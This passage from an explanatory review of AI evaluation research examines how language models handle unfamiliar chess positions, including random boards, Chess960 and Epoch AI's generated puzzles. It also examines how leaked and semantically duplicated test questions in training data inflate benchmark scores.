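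Memorized answers could explain much of the good play in common positions. In one position from the Ruy López, a popular opening, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning both chose the standard reply. Thousands of game records contain that position followed by that reply, so a model trained on them has seen almost the same question with its answer. The random-move positions do not appear in the database, so a model has to apply what it has learned from similar positions.

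Reasoning made a large difference. With moderate effort, GPT-5 lost an average of about 12 centipawns on common positions and 299 on random-placement ones.

| GPT-5 | Common | Random-move | Random-placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Reduction | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Tokens per position, moderate reasoning | 3,426 | 11,800 | 16,953 |

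(The losses with minimal reasoning, and the 72, are calculated from the overall average and the reductions that Pleiss and colleagues report.) With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on random-move positions but made them on about 12% of random-placement positions. Each illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, so together they account for roughly 120 of the 299 centipawns.

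Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorized, because the loss fell by 22.5% per 1,000 reasoning tokens on common positions but by only 3.8% on random-placement ones. GPT-5 reasoned for about five times as long on the random-placement positions, which makes this comparison weak. The total reduction cannot exceed 100%, so dividing it by many more tokens almost guarantees a smaller figure. The total reduction was largest for random-move positions, which the model is very unlikely to have memorized.

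### Whether the unfamiliar positions were simply harder

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that their groups differ in more than familiarity. The most important difference may be how often the player to move is in check. A player in check must make a move that ends the check, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. In one random-placement position, White was in check and had a pawn one step from promotion. GPT-3.5 ignored the check and tried to promote the pawn.

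The side to move was in check in 54% of random-placement positions, and these positions accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random-placement boards, depending on the model. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the positions with a check and only 0.9% of those without one, so it had learned to move the pieces legally even on very strange boards, and almost all of its remaining difficulty was with check. The weaker models also had trouble when there was no check. In those positions, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% on random-move boards to 51.7% on random-placement ones.

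Claude's rate of 72.0% also includes many incomplete answers. Pleiss and colleagues limited its replies to 1,024 tokens, which cut off 200 of the 500 replies for random-placement positions. In all 200, Claude had started to reason in free text, although the prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format. Among the other 300 replies, 54.3% contained an illegal move. The rate without the limit could be higher or lower than 54.3%, since Claude probably wrote more about the positions it found hardest.

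Move quality is harder to compare between groups than legality. Most sensible moves in a balanced opening lose little, and a random legal move in a common position lost only about 100 centipawns. In a position with undefended pieces and exposed kings, one mistake can lose a queen. Lc0, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, lost an average of about 4 centipawns in one group and 54 in another. It was not trained on human games, so memorizing them cannot explain the difference. However, it trained on games from the usual starting position, so randomly placed pieces may be unfamiliar to it too.

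Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players, who would have been a useful comparison. They argue that people who know the rules would need longer on a strange board but would still make legal moves. They cite an experiment in which players detected checks more slowly when letters replaced the usual piece symbols, but kept their error rate below 1%. Detecting checks is much simpler than choosing a move on a random board. The experiment gives some support to the claim about legal moves, but it doesn't show how much worse people would play.

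Most of the runs also used little or no reasoning, which limits what they show about the models' progress. On random-placement positions, the average loss fell by only 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which Pleiss and colleagues describe as a sign of diminishing returns. But raising GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to moderate reduced the loss by another 65%.

The change from common to random-move positions is the best evidence that familiarity matters. Random-move positions include few checks and no impossible arrangements of pieces, yet Gemini's illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 8.2% and Claude's from 2.2% to 17.0%. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning did not show this rise in illegal moves, but its average loss was still about six times as high on random-move positions as on common ones. Some of that increase is probably due to the positions being harder, and the study cannot separate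 the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. Doing so would require training similar models on different amounts of chess and testing them on the same positions.

### A small model trained only on chess puzzles

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained versions of KinGPT, a language model with 25 million parameters, on different chess data. The chess-trained models that Tang compared it with have 3 or 4 billion parameters. KinGPT's training data contained only chess positions, each followed by the best move. One version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions from Lichess, another on 54,681 positions from games between Stockfish and weaker versions of itself, and a third on both sets.

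Tang tested the models on 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate in one, two or three moves. The puzzles contain 600 positions in which the model has to find a move.

| Version of KinGPT | Training positions | Best moves found | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 13,341,057 | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| Engine games | 54,681 | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 84.6% | 99.5% |

ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on chess games, puzzles and websites, found only 27.9% of the best moves on the same test. A very small model can therefore beat a much larger one if it has been trained on enough questions of the right kind.

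Tang set aside the test puzzles before training the puzzle version of KinGPT and removed any training position that exactly matched a test position, so the model could not have achieved its score by looking up stored answers. It must have learned patterns that apply to new puzzles, such as how a rook gives checkmate to a king trapped behind its own pawns. Such patterns recur in thousands of puzzles, so learning them is task exposure rather than a leak of the test.

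The training data could still contain semantic duplicates of some test puzzles. Tang's filter counts two positions as different even if they differ only in a pawn that has nothing to do with the checkmate, but learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Such near-copies are hard to distinguish from ordinary practice puzzles, since all puzzles of a given type have much in common. But even if a few test puzzles had near-copies, the score would still be evidence that KinGPT can solve new mate puzzles from the same collection.

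The engine-game version's 2.2% could be due to the small amount of training data, the kind of data, or both, so it does not show that practice on games does not help with puzzles. This version had less than one two-hundredth as many training positions as the puzzle version, and training probably repeated each one thousands of times. It also made illegal moves in more than 70% of the test positions, so it had not learned how the pieces move. To separate the effects of the amount and kind of data, Tang would have to train a version on 54,681 puzzle positions or on 13 million positions from games.

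Tang's main argument does not depend on that comparison. Other researchers have presented high puzzle scores as evidence that a model understands chess or has expert knowledge. KinGPT gets such scores even though it can only name a move for a position. A puzzle score therefore needs supporting evidence, such as results from whole games or from positions of a different kind.

### Chess rules on boards outside the training data

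Pleiss and colleagues take illegal moves on strange boards as a sign that language models have not properly learned the rules. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found that a model trained only on chess followed the rules much better. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and has 270 million parameters. They trained it to predict Stockfish's move in more than 500 million positions and did not stop it from choosing illegal moves.

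Mészáros and colleagues controlled what the model saw in training by removing every position in which a player had two bishops on squares of the same color or more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens. These positions are possible after a pawn promotes, but they are rare. They then tested the model on these positions and on others even less like its training data.

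| Test boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than usual | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Only kings, 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model had never seen a board with fifteen knights, but it made a legal move about 90% of the time. It must have learned rules for individual pieces that it could apply on new boards. Similarly, on puzzles with extra pieces or same-colored bishops, its only illegal moves were with a pinned piece, one that must stay where it is to protect its king. It did this in 4 of 342 positions with a pin.

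These results seem to contradict the study by Pleiss and colleagues, but the tests differed in difficulty and the models differed in training. On the boards with many knights and rooks, all of those pieces belonged to White, who was to move, so White could not be in check. In the random-placement positions, the player to move was in check more than half of the time. Mészáros and colleagues trained on an enormous amount of chess and nothing else, while the share of chess in the data for Gemini or Claude is unknown. The amount seems to matter, since KinGPT's rate of legal moves rose from 28.3% with about 55,000 positions to 98.5% with 13 million. A transformer can evidently learn the rules well enough to use them on unfamiliar boards, so the design of general language models does not make their high rates of illegal moves unavoidable.

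The proportion of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice fell much more sharply than the proportion that were legal. Whole games are a better test of strength than matching Stockfish's first choice, because a position may have many equally good moves. At the start of a game, for example, several openings are about equally good, so a model can disagree with Stockfish without making a mistake.

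Chess960 is a chess variant that starts with the pieces behind the pawns in one of 960 arrangements, including the normal one. This makes memorized openings useless, but the rest of the game is almost the same as ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues had their model play 500 games of each variant against the five weakest levels of Stockfish. In ordinary chess it finished third of the six players, above level 2. In Chess960 it finished fifth, ahead of only level 0, even though a full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. The share of its moves that were legal fell only slightly, from 99.92% to 99.36%.

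On Lichess, where it played people and programs, the model was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so both sides play worse when the pieces start on unusual squares. Stockfish calculates its moves in either variant and its play weakens much less, so games against it can reveal a weakness in the model that its Lichess ratings don't show.

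A test by Ruoss and colleagues fits this explanation. Against programs on Lichess, their smallest model, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in Chess960. (OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a strong chess player in 2023, was rated 1755 in ordinary chess.) Illegal moves cannot explain the 515-point drop, because the researchers let their model choose only among legal moves. The difference is a rough measure, since Lichess rates the two variants separately. Nobody tested the larger models this way, and they might have lost less. Although the model had learned to evaluate positions and had never been given openings to memorize as such, its evaluations were much less accurate when the pieces began on unusual squares.

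*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used one of these unusual starting positions to test GPT-4, a general language model. GPT-4 had to judge whether sequences of four opening moves were legal. In half of the test, the pieces stood on their normal squares, and in the other half, the knights and bishops had swapped places. After the swap, White can no longer begin by moving a knight to f3, but can move one to g3, which is illegal from the normal position.

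| GPT-4's instructions | Normal start | Knights and bishops swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 73.8% | 50.0% |
| Reason step by step | 87.8% | 53.6% |

Exactly half of the 400 openings in each version were legal, so a model could score 50% by guessing. GPT-4 did well with the normal starting position but scored barely above chance when the knights and bishops were swapped. When Wu and colleagues asked where those pieces stood, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, but it could not use that information to decide whether a move was legal.

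This comparison avoids some of the problems with random boards, because both versions have the same pieces, the same rules and sequences of the same length, and neither requires judging whether a move is good. It is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar positions. But it is the oldest of these tests and predates reasoning models. Given how much moderate reasoning helped GPT-5 with strange boards, a recent model would probably do far better.

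Wu and colleagues found similar drops when they changed the rules of other tasks, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. But models that did better on a normal task usually did better on its unusual version too. They conclude that a model can rely on memorized procedures and also have some general ability, so a drop on the unusual version does not mean the normal score came entirely from memorization.

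### Epoch AI's newly generated puzzles

The research organization Epoch AI generated the 100 positions in its benchmark *Chess Puzzles* (2025) by computer so that they would not appear in any other source. A program plays six random moves for each side, which takes the game away from known openings. The chess engine Stockfish then plays at a randomly chosen strength until the game ends. Afterward, Stockfish at full strength searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weaker player missed. The program discards positions where the best move captures an undefended piece or takes a piece with a less valuable one. About five games yield one puzzle.

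In the benchmark Epoch AI published on December 10, 2025, the model receives a position in FEN and has to name the one correct move. It may use up to a million tokens, which allows far more reasoning than most runs by Pleiss and colleagues. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random guess has about a 3% chance of being correct. When the benchmark was published, every leading model scored below 40%.

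Epoch AI also gave five chess players 20 randomly chosen puzzles each, to solve without a chess engine.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

Every player did at least as well as the best model of December 2025, although the sampled puzzles were harder than the full set of 100, with models scoring 5.4 points lower on them on average. The individual human scores are imprecise because each puzzle is worth 5 points, and they do not follow the players' ratings closely. But they show that strong players often miss the right move when they spend a few minutes on each puzzle, so a model that scores 40% is not failing at something every competent player finds easy.

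Epoch AI has human scores for comparison, which Pleiss and colleagues lacked, but it has no matching set of familiar puzzles. Its results therefore cannot show how much of a model's difficulty comes from unfamiliar positions and how much from puzzles that are hard for anyone. The positions are also much closer to ordinary chess than randomly placed pieces are, because an engine plays sensible moves after the six random ones.

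On October 14, 2026, Epoch AI released version 2 of the benchmark and ran it on every model it could. The scores were broadly similar to those from version 1 but not exactly comparable. An outside audit had found that several configurations of Claude often used up their tokens without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. The new version prompts a model to continue if its reply is cut short, and asks for an immediate answer if it reaches the overall limit. The same kind of failure had raised Claude's rate of illegal moves in the study by Pleiss and colleagues, so neither result reflected only how well it played chess.

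Epoch AI has also made the benchmark and its puzzle generator public. The 100 positions could now enter training data, but the generator can replace them with new ones, and with harder ones as models improve. A developer could also use the generator to produce millions of training puzzles, much as Tang trained KinGPT on Lichess puzzles. The test positions would still be new to that model, but a high score would mainly show that it had practiced this type of puzzle.

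## How far leaked and reworded test questions raise scores

ROT13 and chess show how much practice can raise a score when the test questions are new. To measure the effect of leaked questions, researchers add them to a model's training data and compare its score with that of a model trained without them. The gain has ranged from nothing to more than 50 points. It grew with the number of copies and usually with the size of the model, and it shrank as the model trained on other text. Reworded questions sometimes raised scores as much as exact copies did, and developers' filters for test material caught very few of them.

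### Why the comparison needs a clean run

An evaluator who knows which questions leaked could mark them all wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) does this for four open base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. It counts a question as leaked if a model, after answering a different question, continues by writing out the leaked question in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. Marking those problems wrong lowers its GSM8K score from 91% to 17%. Its average over 20 benchmarks falls by 16.6 points, which moves it from first to last among the four models. The other three models' averages fall by 1.3 to 5.0 points.

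This adjustment assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak, which means setting b to zero in the formula for inflation. A late-2026 model could surely solve many school-level problems it had never seen, so 74 points is far too high an estimate of inflation on GSM8K. For a model that recites little, the adjustment could instead be too small, because it misses any leaked question that the model answers from memory but does not write out unprompted.

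*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the effect of leaked answers using a test where the score without them is known. Each task shows four possible values and gives no clue to which is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the answer can only guess. Singh trained two add-ons for each model, gave each add-on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and tested both on all the tasks. Every task was therefore attempted by one version of the model that had seen its answer and one that had not. Across two models and two kinds of programming task, exposure raised accuracy from about 25% to between 28% and 36%, a gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gain.

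These gains are surprisingly small, given that training repeated each answer 64 times. They varied by a factor of three between conditions and depend on settings such as how strongly Singh applied the add-ons, so no single figure could be used to correct scores for other models or benchmarks.

### Copies, timing and model size in machine translation

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, measured how leaked translation tests affected models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They searched their training data for the test sentences, found about 10% of them, and removed those from the test. They then trained a clean model of each size on 325 billion tokens. To make each contaminated version, they took a copy of the clean model saved partway through training and continued training it on the same data in the same order, but with test sentences replacing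 some of the data.

One translation study trained a smaller and a larger language model on data that included 1, 10 or 100 copies of each test sentence with its translation. The copies appeared 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or were spread between the 30% and 90% points. The study scored translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Contamination raised scores by at most about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much.

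More copies generally inflated scores more, and timing also mattered. When 100 copies appeared early in the 8-billion-parameter model's training, its German-to-English score jumped to around 70, then fell to around 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Late copies caused a smaller jump but a larger final gain, and spreading the copies out left the largest final gain. Spread-out copies are probably the most realistic case, because developers usually shuffle their training data and popular benchmarks appear on many web pages.

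Professionally translated test sentences are good training material, so some of the gain could have been a real improvement in translation. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues also measured the gain on the following year's test, which they had not added to the training data. The gain was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated test than on the new one, so most of it was limited to the contaminated test. Adding only the original sentences, or only the translations, had little consistent effect.

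The 2.5-fold difference between the larger model's gain and the smaller one's is a rough estimate, and it may not be due to size alone. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one saw eight times as much text per parameter. Kocyigit and colleagues also used only one starting point and one data order, because repeating every run would have cost too much. A BLEU point also means different things at different levels of quality.

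Contamination also had almost no effect for languages that the researchers had otherwise left out of the training data. The larger model scored below 2 BLEU on Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese, both without the test sentences in its training data and with 100 copies of them. A model apparently has to learn something about the material before it can memorize an answer in a usable form.

### How further training weakens the effect

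Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, varied the amount of training as well as model size. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, kept 10,000 out of the training data, and added each of the others 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. Since all the groups had the same mix of benchmarks, accuracy on the 10,000 unseen questions is a good estimate of b for the leaked ones. The table shows results for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the Chinchilla scaling law recommends for a fixed computing budget.

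| Parameters | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Four copies of each test question in the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16. From this, Bordt and colleagues infer that a single copy of each question could raise the 774-million-parameter model's score by as much as 3 points, although the copies would make up only 0.003% of its training data.

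Most current models train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which weakens the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended amount, but nothing measurable at 15 times the recommended amount. In another run, the researchers added all the copies early. After further training on new text totaling five times the recommended amount, even the questions with 144 copies had lost their advantage. When the researchers instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so the model needed new text to forget the questions.

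A similar test on a larger model, OLMo-7B, showed the same pattern. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

Part of the explanation may be weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and λ is the strength of the decay, the share of an early adjustment that remains after T steps is

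(1 − γλ)^T.

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, for example, each training step removes 0.003% of what remains of an earlier update's contribution to the model's weights, and about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, the models forgot the test questions even faster. Bordt and colleagues applied the calculation to published training settings and estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because early data also affects how a model learns from later data.

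Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one with added test questions and one without, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, and questions that appeared only in the first quarter of training had no measurable effect on the final model. But *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the forgetting experiment, found a significant effect for questions with 144 copies after further training on five times the recommended amount of data.

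Forgetting gives less protection than these results might suggest, because it works best when all the copies come early in training. Bordt and colleagues also found that questions spread evenly through training had the largest effect, even compared with questions near the end. Developers also often save their most carefully selected data for last, including the small sets of exercises where benchmark questions have often turned up.

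### Effects that return after post-training

A model that seems to have forgotten a test may still have an advantage on it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four small open models another 25 billion tokens of general training. In one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, the set of basic Python exercises. By the end of training, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones.

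The researchers then put both versions through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, using only the benchmarks' official practice questions. The contaminated model scored more than 2 points higher in nearly every case, and about 4 points higher in one. It had evidently retained something from the test questions that did not show up in the earlier comparison. These gaps are small, and the error estimates do not cover chance differences between training runs, but a gap appeared in both model families and on both benchmarks.

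After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also scored somewhat higher than uncontaminated models on GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K, and on HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect this is partly because the leaked questions were high-quality exercises in exactly the test's format.

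Questions that leak during post-training have little time to fade. *Benchleaking* effects at this stage can be large even with few copies.

 

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The first was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six science and mathematics benchmarks. The second was fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of those benchmarks, about 3,700 examples in all, and averaged 53.3%. The third was fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. Including the leaked questions therefore raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half of the 18.7 points gained by using 80 times as much clean data.

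### Whether memorized questions help with reworded ones

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH. MATH is a set of 5,000 competition problems for which models must write out a solution instead of choosing an option. With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of models trained with no copies. At around 100 copies, it jumped to nearly the maximum.

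A hundred copies is far more than the four that sufficed for multiple-choice questions. One reason is probably that a faint memory can be enough to choose between four options, while a written solution requires the model to recall a long series of steps. The copies' share of the training data matters too. One copy of MATH is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest one's. Few real training sets would contain anything close to those shares.

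The models had begun to learn the solutions well before their accuracy rose. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

L = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R)),

where L is the model's average loss per token on the test solutions and C is the amount of computation spent on training. As C grows, the last term shrinks toward zero, so E is the lowest loss that more computation could ever reach. E was 3.59 without contamination, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for each correct token, and 0.035 with 316 copies, or about 97%. Nearly every model trained with even one copy had a loss below 3.59. If the curve holds, no amount of clean training would have had the same effect on the loss as that single copy, even though it did not yet help the models to solve the problems.

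When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero at every level of contamination. The models had memorized the text of particular problems and could not solve equivalent ones. However, the models were very small and could solve almost no MATH problems without contamination, so they had little mathematical skill to build on.

Wei and colleagues' models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also improved little on questions other than the exact ones they had trained on. Including one copy of the test questions in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on those questions in three benchmarks, but accuracy on the other questions in those benchmarks barely changed and sometimes fell. Training on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, did not help the models answer the originals.

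This evidence suggests that semantic duplicates are mostly harmless when they are scattered among billions of tokens of web text in pretraining. Fine-tuning on worked solutions has given quite different results.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues studied soft contamination, which is contamination by semantic duplicates. They searched Olmo 3's training data for duplicates of four benchmarks, then trained models on such duplicates to measure the effect on the models' scores.

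The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of the text from earlier stages. Spiesberger and colleagues used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the embeddings a and b of a test question and a training text by their cosine similarity,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. High similarity does not prove that two texts pose the same problem, so they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge every pair. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs it had marked as duplicates.

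Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest match for each CodeForces problem would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of them. For MuSR, a set of long stories that require reasoning, the researchers found no duplicates or similar problems.

Most of the duplicates differed in more than wording. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems looked different but could be solved with the same algorithm. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it with an exercise on finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list. The method for the second problem also solves the first, but only if the solver thinks to replace each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1. The pair counts as a duplicate only because the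 study defines duplicates broadly.

The judge's errors also affect the estimates. Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. They call their figures lower bounds for this reason, and because they searched only a small part of the earlier training text. But the judge also marked 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. With 500 pairs for each problem, that rate could produce about 20 false matches per problem, so the claim that every MBPP problem has a duplicate depends on the second check. Still, a huge collection of code very likely contains most basic Python exercises. The risk of false matches is smaller for CodeForces, where the judge made no such errors.

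The main problem with ZebraLogic was that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the benchmark's logic puzzles. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. But the score had already risen by 10 points in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates, so general improvement could also explain part of the later rise. Measuring how much would require running the last stage without the copies.

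### How few duplicates the filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published decontamination methods, mostly string filters, to the duplicates they had found.

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's filter | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's filter | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | 0.04% |
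| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The low rates are expected for problems that share an algorithm but not their wording. The Olmo team had already filtered this data, which probably removed many of the obvious copies before the search began, so the rates do not mean that the filters miss 90% of all test material. The table shows that a developer can honestly report decontaminating a training set that still contains many semantic duplicates.

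### Fine-tuning on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half to measure how duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen questions), with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. For each benchmark, they also chose a control, a related benchmark whose questions were not in the added training data. They call it shallow generalization when duplicates raise accuracy on the unseen questions but not on the control.

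| Benchmark (control) | Added training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | 66% | 66% | 28% |
| | Exact duplicates | 88% | 87% | 28% |
| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48% | 43% | 50% |
| | Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 36–39% | 36–37% | 49–51% |
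| | Semantic duplicates, most heavily altered | 28% | 28% | 50% |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | 46% | 46% | 55% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63% | 49% | 49% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55% | 54% | 67% |

(The scores without added data are single figures for each benchmark, repeated here for both halves.)

The MuSR questions were murder mysteries with two suspects. Training on duplicates of half of them, exact or not, raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, so the model gained little from recalling particular answers. It seems to have learned how to solve this type of mystery, probably by imitating solutions written by Claude, which scored 92% itself. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead, the fine-tuned model reached only about 82%.

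This makes it hard to distinguish the effect of duplicates from that of practice. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained the model on the most similar non-duplicate texts in Olmo 3's data, and its MuSR score hardly changed. They conclude that duplicates help for reasons other than a similar topic. But the data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, so even these texts were not very similar to the test questions. A better comparison would train the model on new murder mysteries, with solutions by Claude, that don't share their logic with any test question. If these also added 20 points, the gain would be due to practice with the task.

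Training on semantic duplicates did not raise accuracy on ZebraLogic. Accuracy fell by almost 9 points when the training puzzles had shuffled clues, changed categories and reworded text all at once. The researchers suggest that so many changes made the training puzzles and solutions too different from the test. Training on exact duplicates raised accuracy, including on the half of the test held out as unseen. However, Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test puzzles, so many of the "unseen" ones were not new to it.

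On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly helped with the questions they copied, as expected from memorization. Semantic duplicates added 9 points on the seen half, 7 on the unseen half, and 12 on HumanEval. With about 200 questions in each half, the 7-point gain could be due to chance, and even the 12-point gain is only about twice its standard error. If the HumanEval gain is real, the improvement went beyond shallow generalization. The training data included several different correct solutions to each exercise, so training on it may simply have been good practice at programming.

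HumanEval was also the best of the three controls. TrueDetective was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only slightly above the 24% expected from guessing, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that flat scores on these controls are only weak evidence that the gains did not transfer. The experiments clearly show that duplicates can raise scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark, but they don't show that the improvement is limited to that benchmark.

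### The gain at a realistic rate of duplicates

Few developers would fine-tune a model only on duplicates of a test, so Spiesberger and colleagues also estimated how common duplicates are in real training data. For MBPP, about 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a test problem were semantic duplicates of it. That is roughly 4 duplicates of each test problem per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004).

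They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples. In the contaminated versions, four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions replaced 500 of these examples. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Half | Clean data | Exact duplicates | Semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
| | Unseen | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% |
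| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 99.2% | 73.6% |
| | Unseen | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 100.0% | 77.6% |
| | Unseen | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

On the unseen half, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points over clean data in all three models. (An earlier version of the study gave 13 to 19 points, as does *soft contamination*, a web page by one of its authors.) Exact duplicates let the Qwen models answer almost every seen question correctly. On unseen questions, exact duplicates helped the Qwen models about as much as semantic duplicates did, but they did not help Olmo 3.

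Of the three results, the one for Olmo 3 is the weakest evidence that the duplicates helped. After five passes, the clean and contaminated versions scored about the same on unseen questions, at 57.4% and 56.5%. Over the next five, the contaminated version gained 6 points and the clean one lost 6, which left the clean one close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects. More than half of the final gap therefore came from the clean model getting worse. The Qwen models trained on clean data did not decline like this, so the gains for Qwen are better evidence.

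The rate of 4 in 10,000 is realistic for MBPP, whose basic Python exercises are probably among the most frequently duplicated test questions. It may not be realistic for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data that the researchers searched. Adding duplicates of 125 questions at once also made murder mysteries 5% of the training examples, while the clean data contained none. The contaminated models therefore had far more practice at the task, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that practice from the effect of duplicating particular questions.

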